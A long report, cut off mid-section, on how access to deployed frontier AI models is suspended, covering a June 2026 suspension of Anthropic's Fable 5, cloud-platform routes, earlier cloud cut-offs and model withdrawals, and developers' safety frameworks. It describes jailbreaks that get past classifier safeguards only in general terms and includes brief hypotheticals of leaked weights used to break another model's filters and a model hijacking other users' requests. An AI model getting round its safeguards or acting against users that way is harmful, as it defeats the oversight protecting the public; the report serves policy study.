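# Suspending access to frontier AI models over security concerns: criteria, precedents and the role of cloud platforms

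## How access to a deployed AI model is suspended

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer, three days after releasing them. The US government had ordered it to bar foreign nationals from both models, but Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 1 July.

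A suspension temporarily stops access to a model that people already use. It is a withdrawal if it covers all customers, and a cut-off if it covers one customer or one class of customers. How quickly access stops and who has to act depend mostly on where the model runs and who runs it.

### Two routes to a model

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic does not give its customers the weights. Customers send text over the internet to machines that run the model, and get text back.

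A user can access Fable 5 directly through Anthropic's app or through a program that calls Anthropic's application programming interface (API). Anthropic checks the account or access key, runs the model and bills the user. It also holds the model's weights, decides who gets an account, and can end access without asking anyone.

The other route is through a cloud platform, which offers other companies' models alongside its own computing services. One such platform is Amazon Bedrock, run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to *Data protection*, a page of the Bedrock manual, after a provider delivers a model, AWS copies the provider's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, and the provider cannot access them. Anthropic therefore has no direct control over this second working copy of its model.

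AWS also does most of the checking. The programmer's request carries an AWS credential, and AWS's *Request access to models* lists what the account behind it needs: the right permissions, a valid payment method and, for Anthropic's models, a one-time form. The form covers the company's name, website, industry, intended users and planned use. The customer gets access as soon as it submits the form, and one of Bedrock's two technical entry points does not require the form. The form has no field for anyone's nationality, which partly explains why Anthropic could not carry out the June order as written.

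Anthropic also makes human review of suspicious traffic a condition of using Fable 5. AWS enforces this through its *Data retention* rules, under which Bedrock rejects requests from any account that has not agreed to let AWS keep its prompts for up to 30 days and have staff read them. At the June launch, customers also had to consent to sharing their prompts with Anthropic. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* objected that regulated companies had chosen Bedrock to avoid such sharing. AWS has since dropped the sharing but kept the review. When AWS (2026) announced the successor model Fable 5.1 in September, it described a category of "Covered Models" that are subject to Anthropic's extra rules on retention, review and access wherever customers buy them.

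Two arrangements fall between these routes. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes one in which the customer logs in and pays through AWS but Anthropic operates the model. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes another, in which Microsoft handles login and billing while Anthropic runs the models, some on Microsoft's machines and Fable and Mythos on its own. Google Cloud sells both a Google-managed and an Anthropic-managed version of Claude. Customers therefore can't reliably tell from the invoice who can turn the model off. As of late 2026, the main routes compare as follows.

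| Route | Who runs the model | Who checks the customer | Who can stop the model for everyone on that route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's app and API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS at login; Anthropic at sign-up | Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google | Google |
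| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, plus Anthropic's first-use form | AWS |

In June, Anthropic could close its own service directly, but it had to ask AWS to revoke access on Bedrock. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), an outage tracker's copy of the AWS status notice, records that Anthropic "asked us to revoke access".

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A request that passes the account checks then goes through the safeguards, and weaknesses in these safeguards led to the June order. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It also runs safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block any they flag as dangerous. Afterwards, Anthropic searches stored traffic for patterns of misuse. It expects each layer to fail sometimes and relies on the others to catch what that layer misses. Security engineers call this defence in depth,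 or layered safeguards.

A developer that wants its classifiers to miss fewer dangerous requests has to accept that they will block more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, and it made this band much wider for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch. AWS warns Bedrock users that Fable 5 refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models and tells them to account for refusals when writing their software. Anthropic can also adjust a classifier after release. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a change intended to make one block far fewer benign questions about biology.

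A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour, while a universal one unblocks a whole class, such as most kinds of help with hacking. Getting past a safeguard does not prove that someone obtained anything dangerous, because the classifier also blocks some harmless output as a safety margin. Anthropic put the June finding, in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities, in the mildest group, where a jailbreak obtains only this harmless output. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that reading, but the distinction is valid whoever makes it.

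Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If so, someone will eventually jailbreak every model on the market, and the existence of a jailbreak cannot be the test for withdrawing a model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) made this point on the day of the order, arguing that such a standard would halt new releases across the industry. This argument does not settle how serious a jailbreak would have to be to justify withdrawing a model.

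### From one account to every customer

Developers can restrict access to a model without turning it off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts the available measures into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often users can call the model, limits on what the model can do, bans on particular uses, and shutdown. The report recommends that developers prepare these measures before an incident and choose the ones that fit the threat.

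Closing an account is the smallest of these steps, and the cloud platform can take it too. Under its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* rules, AWS may suspend a customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the terms or fails to answer questions about how it uses the service. AWS sends these questions to the email address on the account, so a company that doesn't check that inbox could lose access.

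A ban on a country or nationality covers far more people and is harder to apply. The June order covered foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers that they now had to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. O'Brien and colleagues had identified part of the difficulty three years earlier: a developer can identify the companies that pay it, but often not the people who use those companies' products.

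Blocking by subject stops one kind of request while letting every customer keep using the model. Classifiers do this routinely, but it becomes a way to suspend access when a developer tightens a classifier after release and blocks requests that were previously allowed. On Bedrock, the customer's software receives a refusal and the category of the restriction.

A gentler variant passes the request to a weaker model. AWS said at the June launch that the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health. The user may not know about the switch. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) reported, two days after the launch, that Anthropic had begun to announce such switches following complaints. Anthropic had a reason not to announce them earlier, since a visible notice also shows attackers what triggers the classifier.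 But a silent switch spoils researchers' results, because they cannot tell which model they are testing. The automatic switch is not available on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, where customers have to program their own.

A developer can also limit access to organisations it has approved. Anthropic did this from the start with its strongest cybersecurity models. Gerstenhaber (2026), a Google Cloud vice-president, announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview would go to a select group of the platform's customers under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. A list of approved organisations can also reduce the disruption from a suspension. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended for everyone, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping such a list in advance, so that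 organisations such as hospitals or power companies need not lose a model at the same time as everyone else.

The last measure is to withdraw the model from all customers. This does the most damage to people who have built on the model, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries the sudden loss could lead to deaths. It is also the simplest measure to carry out, because every narrower one requires a way to tell users or requests apart, such as proof of identity, a classifier that recognises dangerous requests or a list of vetted organisations. In June the government asked for one class of user to be cut off, but nobody could distinguish those users from the rest, so every customer lost access to the models.

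### Planned retirement and withheld release

Developers also routinely retire old models, on a schedule, to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. On 23 November 2026, for example, the company told developers that Claude Opus 4.5 would be retired on 22 January 2027. Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own retirement dates. Under Anthropic's schedule, Fable 5 will not be retired before 9 June 2027, a year after its launch, but it could still be suspended before then. Anthropic has also promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, so it could in principle bring a retired model back.

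In a withheld release, the developer finishes a model but decides not to release it generally, offering it to no one or only to selected users. Mythos Preview was withheld in this way in April. The same concern may lead a developer to withhold a model or to suspend one, but withholding affects far fewer people because hardly anyone has built anything that depends on the model yet.

### Why published weights are beyond recall

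The June order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. By 8:50 pm Anthropic had posted a suspension notice, which is preserved in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). The AWS notice followed at 9:26 pm. Further down the chain, the web-hosting company Netlify, which passes customers' requests on to Claude, reported at 4:25 the next morning that requests to Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). Anthropic and a handful of partners were able to shut off a model on general sale worldwide in about four hours because every request had to pass through machines they controlled.

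Once a model's weights have been published, stolen or leaked, the developer can no longer cut off all access to the model, because copies sit on computers that it does not own and cannot find. Deleting the download page does not stop those copies from working, and the people who hold them can remove their safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models.

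In one hypothetical scenario, the weights of a strong model leak, and nobody can withdraw it. People use it to devise attacks on the filters of a second, more capable model that its developer serves remotely, and the filters fail faster than the developer can repair them. The developer considers keeping the service open for trusted customers but decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it shuts the model down for everyone.

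A copy on a cloud platform falls between these two cases. Anthropic cannot delete Fable 5 from Bedrock itself, but it knows where the copy is and has a contract with AWS, which runs it. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to be especially careful with partners that hold weights. In June AWS did as Anthropic asked, within the hour as far as the public notices show. If AWS had disagreed, Anthropic would have had to argue its case.

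### Who starts a suspension, and what to ask about it

The developer, a cloud platform or a government can start a suspension. The developer can act on its own tests or on an outside report. A cloud platform can act against a customer, and on access routes where it runs its own copy of the model, it is also physically able to stop the model. A government with the legal power can order either company to act.

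More than one party is usually involved in a suspension, so it is easy to attribute the decision to the wrong one. In June, Amazon's researchers supplied the finding and the US government ordered a bar on foreign nationals. Anthropic extended the bar to everyone because it saw no other way to comply, and AWS then cut off access through Bedrock at Anthropic's request.

Four questions help to keep such cases apart.

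- **Trigger:** what evidence, event or rule set off the decision? In June even this was unclear at first, because the government's letter gave no details of its security concern and Anthropic had to work out which report lay behind it.
- **Decision-maker:** who chose to stop access, and who chose how wide the stop would be?
- **Notice:** how long did customers have between learning of the stop and losing the model, and who told them?
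- **Review:** could anyone other than the decision-maker examine the evidence, overturn the decision or settle when access should return?

Review is the easiest of the four to leave until too late. O'Brien and colleagues include among their shutdown options a ban on restoring a model until an independent reviewer approves. This establishes who decides whether the model returns, but it doesn't help a customer or developer who thinks the suspension was wrong.

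## Cloud cut-offs and model withdrawals from 2010 to 2024

Between 2010 and 2024, AWS cut off two well-known websites, one over leaked government documents and the other over posts that encouraged violence. Meta, Google and OpenAI each withdrew or restricted an AI service that the public was already using, over invented facts, inaccurate pictures and the handling of personal data respectively. None of these five cases was about what a model could help an attacker do, but in each one someone had to decide how much to switch off, how much warning to give and whether to restore it.

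### WikiLeaks and Parler

WikiLeaks, which was releasing thousands of classified US government documents, moved its site to AWS in late 2010 after attackers disrupted it at its previous host. On 30 November, staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, questioned Amazon about its relationship with WikiLeaks, according to Kyiv Post's *Amazon blocks out WikiLeaks, but denies US pressure*. The next day the site was gone from AWS. PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010) describes a morning of patchy service, followed by an announcement from WikiLeaks and a statement from Lieberman, whose staff had learned of the removal from Amazon that morning.

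AWS said in a statement on 2 December, which Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010) reprinted, that a government inquiry had not prompted the decision and that WikiLeaks had broken several of its terms. One of these, which the Columbia Journalism Review quoted, required customers to own or control the rights to their content and to ensure that it would not injure anyone. WikiLeaks called the company cowardly and accused it of lying (*Phys.org*, *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying*, 2010).

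Given the timing, Senator Lieberman's questions probably played a part in AWS's decision. But he had no power to order a cut-off, AWS did have a contractual ground, and nobody outside the company can tell whether his questions or the contract weighed more. Lieberman was concerned about national security, while AWS gave breach of contract as its reason. The lack of a formal order mattered to WikiLeaks, because it could have challenged an order in court as a government decision. Without one, it could only have argued with AWS about the terms of service.

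Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, sued AWS over the suspension of its account. It had run on AWS since June 2018. On 9 January 2021, three days after supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 pm Pacific time the following day. AWS said Parler endangered public safety because it had no effective way to remove posts that encouraged violence. AWS claimed it had raised the problem repeatedly in the preceding weeks, but Parler claimed it first heard of a material breach only hours before it went offline.

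Parler sued on 11 January and asked the federal court in Seattle to make AWS restore service while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused ten days later and gave her reasons in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021).

Parler argued that its contract with AWS entitled it to 30 days to fix any breach. The contract did let either side terminate if the other left a material breach uncured for 30 days after notice. But the next clause let AWS terminate immediately on notice whenever it had the right to suspend, and it had that right whenever it determined that the customer was in breach. Parler was therefore guaranteed the 30 days only if AWS chose to terminate under the first clause. AWS maintained that it had only suspended the account, but Rothstein thought this made no difference because the contract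 allowed suspension and termination on the same grounds.

Parler also could not deny the breach, because it admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. Its other main argument was that AWS had conspired to help Twitter by punishing only Parler for the same kind of content. This failed because AWS did not host Twitter's feed. Rothstein accepted that being driven out of business could be an irreparable injury, but Parler had conceded that money could compensate for much of the harm. She also saw no public interest in forcing AWS to host violent posts so soon after the riot. The First Amendment did not apply to AWS's decision because it restricts the government, not private companies.

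The court made this preliminary ruling before either side had to disclose evidence, and Parler could still continue the suit. Rosenblatt (2021), in *Parler loses early legal battle*, reported that Parler was meanwhile relying on a Russian-owned service for a bare-bones website. Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler* noted that an appeal over the injunction would probably become moot if Parler found a new host. A customer that finds a new host after a cut-off may therefore lose its chance of an early ruling from a higher court.

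AWS has a similar right to suspend Bedrock customers who break its terms. But the Parler ruling is a weak guide to what happened in June 2026. Parler lost the case largely because it had breached its contract, whereas the companies cut off from Fable 5 had done nothing wrong.

### Galactica and Gemini

In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, and took it down after three days because it produced false information. O'Brien and colleagues mention it alongside Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down within 16 hours in 2016 because its output was toxic. They argue that both withdrawals caused little disruption because hardly anyone had had time to build anything on either system. They worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model once many other products depend on it.

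Meta's withdrawal of Galactica was also only partial. Meta took down the public demonstration, but researchers could still download the model's weights, which Meta had published.

Google's pause in February 2024 was narrower. On 22 February, it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature, but kept the rest of Gemini running. Users had found that Gemini drew historical figures inaccurately, for example by showing German soldiers of the Second World War as people of several ethnicities. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. It began to restore the feature in late August, starting with paying subscribers.

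Neither case involved security, and no outsider had a formal say in the withdrawal or the return. The Gemini pause lasted about six months, ten times as long as the 2026 suspension of Fable 5. A company has more time for repairs when it can switch off only the faulty part, and the Gemini pause could probably last that long because it removed one function that few businesses needed.

### ChatGPT in Italy

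On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that other users could also have seen names, email addresses and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards. Press reports of the leak led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an inquiry, according to its later decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). On 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

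A security lapse started the inquiry, but the Garante (2023) based its order on other grounds under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It said that OpenAI did not tell users, or the people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data, and that it had no adequate legal basis for training its models on that data. It also said that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum of 13.

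The Garante's president issued the order alone, under an emergency rule that would have made it lapse unless the full board ratified it within 30 days. The board ratified it on 8 April. The order applied as soon as OpenAI received it. OpenAI then had 20 days to tell the Garante what it had done and answer the allegations, which Fortune (2023) reported as 20 days to comply. Ignoring the order could have led to a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of the company's revenue, whichever was higher, and Italian law also provides for prison sentences.

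The Garante restricted what OpenAI could do with one group's personal data but did not tell it to close ChatGPT. A chatbot has to process whatever its users type, and OpenAI had no quick way to run the service in Italy without handling such data. The European Audiovisual Observatory records that OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy.

The block went further than the order by shutting everyone in Italy out of the whole service, including for uses unrelated to the Garante's complaints. But it was narrower in that it did not affect the information about Italians that OpenAI had already used in training, which ChatGPT could still repeat to users outside Italy. Fortune noted at the time that it was unclear whether the Garante wanted to stop that too. None of the Garante's later conditions required OpenAI to retrain its models.

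OpenAI had an easier task than Anthropic would have in June 2026, because it had to block people in one country rather than people of particular nationalities. An IP address roughly reveals which country a user is in.

#### The negotiated return

OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April to offer a meeting. Its leaders spoke with the Garante's board by video two days later, and OpenAI then asked the Garante in writing to lift the order. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order on conditions listed in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

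OpenAI had to meet seven of the nine conditions by 30 April, and the order would stop applying once it had:

- explain on its website how it used people's data for training
- let people in Italy object to that use, whether or not they used ChatGPT
- let them have false information about themselves corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible
- show users the privacy notice before they signed up or returned
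- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data
- give users a way to opt out of such training, if it relied on its own "legitimate interest" instead of their consent
- ask users their age and turn away those who were too young

The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to submit a plan for proper age checks by 31 May and start carrying it out by 30 September. It also had to run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, after agreeing the content with the Garante.

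On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and the Garante let ChatGPT return after a suspension of about four weeks (covered in IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*). Some of the changes were modest. OpenAI was still researching how to correct false statements about people, and in the meantime it offered a form for requesting deletion. New users had to give a date of birth, but OpenAI did not verify it. In effect, the Garante had asked for changes a company could build in under three weeks and left the harder work until after ChatGPT's return.

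The Garante had less leverage over OpenAI once ChatGPT was back online. In May OpenAI presented its information campaign, consisting of a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, advertisements in two papers, a web page and a planned video. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. In June it added that the company's further plans for newspapers and television were unlikely to reach the intended public. The Garante did not block ChatGPT again, but pursued the matter as a ground for a fine.

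#### Review in the courts

OpenAI could have appealed against the March order within 60 days. It negotiated instead, and no appeal appears in the later court record. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI challenged that decision, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's ordinary court, annulled it.

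The judge decided only which regulator had the power to make the Garante's decision, although Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the ruling as overturning the decision's substance. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. In February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such a base, after which the Garante should have handed its pending case to Ireland. The judge did not rule on OpenAI's nine other objections, and the case did not cover the order of March 2023. Three years after the block, no court had decided whether the complaints behind it were justified.

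The judgment also leaves room for another emergency block. The judge noted that the GDPR still allows any national authority to take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. By then the Garante had also restricted the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot, in early 2025 (Garante, 2026).

### The first systematic proposal: "Deployment Corrections"

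In September 2023, five months after ChatGPT returned to Italy, O'Brien and colleagues published "Deployment Corrections". They found very little public work on what a developer should do when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. They cited OpenAI's blocking of ChatGPT in Italy as evidence that companies already had some of the tools for this, but they were concerned with far worse events, such as a model helping someone design a new pathogen.

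Their responses short of withdrawal include reducing how much text the model can take in at once, stopping customers from retraining it, and cutting it off from the web and other software. In one of their scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts a user may send per hour, and users build autonomous agents that kept stalling under the old limit. Someone then uses such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company keeps the model available to everyone but restores the old limit for all except customers such as emergency services. It raises the limit again months later, after identifying the attackers.

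They divide the work into four stages, adapted from the way security teams handle computer break-ins.

1. **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, decides what evidence will trigger which response and who may order it, and agrees on backup systems with customers who cannot do without the model.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** It watches for those triggers, separates real incidents from false alarms and passes serious ones up to people who can act.
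3. **Execution.** It contains the incident, for example by closing an account, and then tries to fix the cause. It also alerts the authorities and helps critical customers to switch to their backups.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** It tests the repaired model, ideally with outsiders, before restoring it. It informs customers, considers refunds and investigates why it missed the problem.

Another scenario concerns who may order a shutdown. A model starts hijacking other users' requests in the middle of the night while the chief executive is asleep, and the head of the security team shuts it down alone, as the company's plan allows. O'Brien and colleagues also point to clinical trials, where either the sponsoring company or an independent safety board can call a halt. The board investigates and makes a recommendation, which regulators review before the trial restarts. Of the five cases above,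 only Italy had anything like this process, and there the regulator that ordered the stop also judged whether to end it.

The report's appendix applies the same reasoning to cloud platforms and recommends that developers, platforms and regulators write a joint plan covering who decides what and when they must inform each other.

O'Brien and colleagues described several obstacles to withdrawing a model. Monitoring a widely used model produces more data than a team can read. If alert thresholds are too low, staff start to ignore the alerts or the company withdraws models unnecessarily, and if they are too high, the company misses a real danger. Commercial incentives are a bigger obstacle, because a company that withdraws its model loses revenue and perhaps its reputation, while a less careful competitor picks up its customers. Contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime add pressure to restore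 a dangerous model early, so the researchers advise developers to include exceptions in them. They also suggest that companies could pool part of their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs.

The follow-up *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restates the scheme and adds that it depends on set thresholds and continuous logging. The harder gap is that none of the three original scenarios includes a government ordering a stop that the developer considers unjustified. In all three, the developer recognises the danger, decides what to do and informs the government. O'Brien and colleagues ask how to settle disputes over whether a capability is dangerous, but leave the question for future research.

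Under the four questions of trigger, decision-maker, notice and review, the five cases compare as follows.

| Case | Trigger | Decision-maker | Notice | Length | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiLeaks, December 2010 | Questions from a senator's staff; AWS cited its terms of service | AWS | None made public | AWS did not restore it | None |
| Parler, January 2021 | Posts encouraging violence, after the Capitol riot | AWS | About a day | Still cut off at the ruling on 21 January | Court refused to order AWS to restore service |
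| Galactica, November 2022 | Invented facts | Meta | None | Demonstration page did not return; weights stayed available | None outside Meta |
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | Data leak, then wider data-protection complaints | Garante restricted data processing; OpenAI chose to block the service | None; the order applied on receipt | About four weeks | Garante's board ratified the order; appeal to a court was possible |
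| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Inaccurate historical pictures | Google | None | About six months | None outside Google |

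## Written criteria and customer cut-offs before the summer of 2026

By the spring of 2026 the large American AI developers had all published rules on which dangers would stop them from releasing a model. They had written much less about what would make them take a released model away from customers. Anthropic had promised to withdraw a model it could not make safe enough, but dropped that promise in February 2026, less than four months before it switched off Fable 5. In 2025, Anthropic and Microsoft cut off several customers, mostly for reasons that had little to do with their safety frameworks.

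### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to publish similar frameworks. The policy archive AGORA reprints their agreement as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to say what it would do if a model reached them. If it could not bring the risks back below the thresholds, it would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model.

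It is unclear whether this covers a model that customers already use, because "deploy" can mean releasing a model or continuing to offer it. The broader reading seems more natural, since the companies agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life and to keep checking whether their safeguards were adequate. But the commitments were voluntary, and they included no procedure for withdrawing a model and no promise to warn the people who depended on it. The companies promised to be open with the public and to give their home governments more detail, but did not mention customers separately.

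### Anthropic's lost withdrawal clause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the most explicit rule. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sorted protections into "AI Safety Levels" and tied them to what a model could do. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon needed the third level, ASL-3.

If a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the company would first try interim measures. It could block some answers, send requests on one subject to a weaker model or make its monitoring more sensitive. Among measures that were safe enough, it would choose those that changed least for customers. If none was enough, it would "de-deploy" the model, replace it with a less capable one and bring the original back once the protections were ready. Anthropic thought it would rarely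 have to do this.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, but they did not have to tell customers. Anthropic also had to document how its protections would work on a partner's systems, which would include a cloud platform, but this requirement did not oblige it to warn the partner of a withdrawal.

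In version 2.2, Anthropic also committed to prepare for "severe jailbreaks or vulnerabilities in deployed models", without defining "severe", and to run exercises for such cases. This included being ready to restrict access in emergencies that it could not handle any other way.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate protections were not ready in time. In dropping that commitment, Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while its competitors continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The company therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

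Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 2 April, no longer includes the withdrawal step. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide how the findings affect deployment. For models capable of automating AI research, the company promises to delay deployment if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Outside these two cases, it "would strongly consider pausing" to make a model safer.

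When Anthropic issued version 3.1 of its policy, it said it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Any company surely has that freedom, but customers can't use the statement to predict when a pause would come. Anthropic updated the policy again on 29 April and 26 May, and listed no new rule on withdrawal in its summaries of the changes. The April update let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic issued version 3.4 on 8 July, after Fable 5 had returned.

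Version 3.1 also had no capability threshold for hacking, a gap that mattered in June. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. In version 2.2, Anthropic had listed cyberattacks only as a capability to keep under study, because it was not yet sure where a threshold should lie or what it should require. Anthropic used its own judgement rather than a published limit when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability.

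### The other developers' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold for hacking capability. A model reaches the "High" level if, for instance, it can automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in real operations. Before release, it then needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

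If reasonable evidence emerges after a model's release that its safeguards are not working as expected, OpenAI undertakes to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Urgent cases can be fast-tracked. OpenAI lists blocking the accounts of users who break its rules as a possible safeguard, but it does not list withdrawing a released model. It has also moved from safety drills to continuous testing, whereas Anthropic's version 2.2 promised exercises. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blog AI Lab Watch called the document underspecified and complained that it did not say what level of assurance safeguards had to reach.

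On 28 May 2026, two weeks before the Fable 5 order, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its threshold for the harms it covers is lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The framework also includes an incident plan, which accepts that the first warning may come from a user, a regulator or the press. Response teams investigate, contain the problem and look for its root cause, and the company works out whether the law requires a report to the authorities. OpenAI may contact others if it thinks this advisable, but the framework states no duty to tell customers.

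Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company draws up a response plan when tests and expert assessments show that a model is approaching a critical capability, including one for cyberattacks. The company also draws on monitoring of released models. Under version 2.0, reprinted in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the plan could include pausing deployment if the available safeguards were not enough. The corresponding passage of version 3.1 omits this. Internal governance bodies are responsible, and the newsletter Frontier Risk objected in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company still answered mainly to its own judgement.

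Microsoft comes closest to a duty to tell customers. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to investigating serious incidents and reporting them to regulators and "impacted customers as appropriate". If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can, and it repeats this promise in its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. However, "as appropriate" lets Microsoft decide whether to tell customers, and a pause in deployment need not mean switching off a model already in use.

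Amazon and Meta published their frameworks in February 2025, and both focus on whether to release a model rather than on withdrawing one or notifying customers. Amazon undertook not to deploy a model that had crossed a critical capability threshold unless it had adequate safeguards, with senior leaders reviewing the evidence. Senior staff at Meta would decide whether to stop developing a model, hold it back or release it with protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists both among twelve companies with provisions on accountability and on updating their policies. Amazon's framework covers the models it develops itself, so it offered no rule for a case in which Amazon found a weakness in a model that it hosted for Anthropic.

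| Framework | Trigger after release | Who decides | Withdrawal named? | Who hears about it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (until February 2026) | Required protections unavailable, or a severe jailbreak | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 (April 2026) | No fixed trigger; regular risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No, but it would consider a pause | Board, Trust and readers of the risk reports |
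| OpenAI, 2025 framework and 2026 legal supplement | Reasonable evidence that safeguards are failing, or a safety incident | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | No | Authorities where the law requires it |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Warning from tests or monitoring | Internal governance bodies | Not among the steps for a response plan | Outside parties, including governments, where it thinks this appropriate |
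| Microsoft, February 2026 | Serious incident, or a risk it cannot mitigate | Company management | A pause in deployment | Regulators and affected customers "as appropriate" |

### How the rules apply to a narrow jailbreak

Suppose outside researchers find a way to make a model point out flaws in certain software. The method does not unblock any other behavior, and nobody is known to have used it to cause harm.

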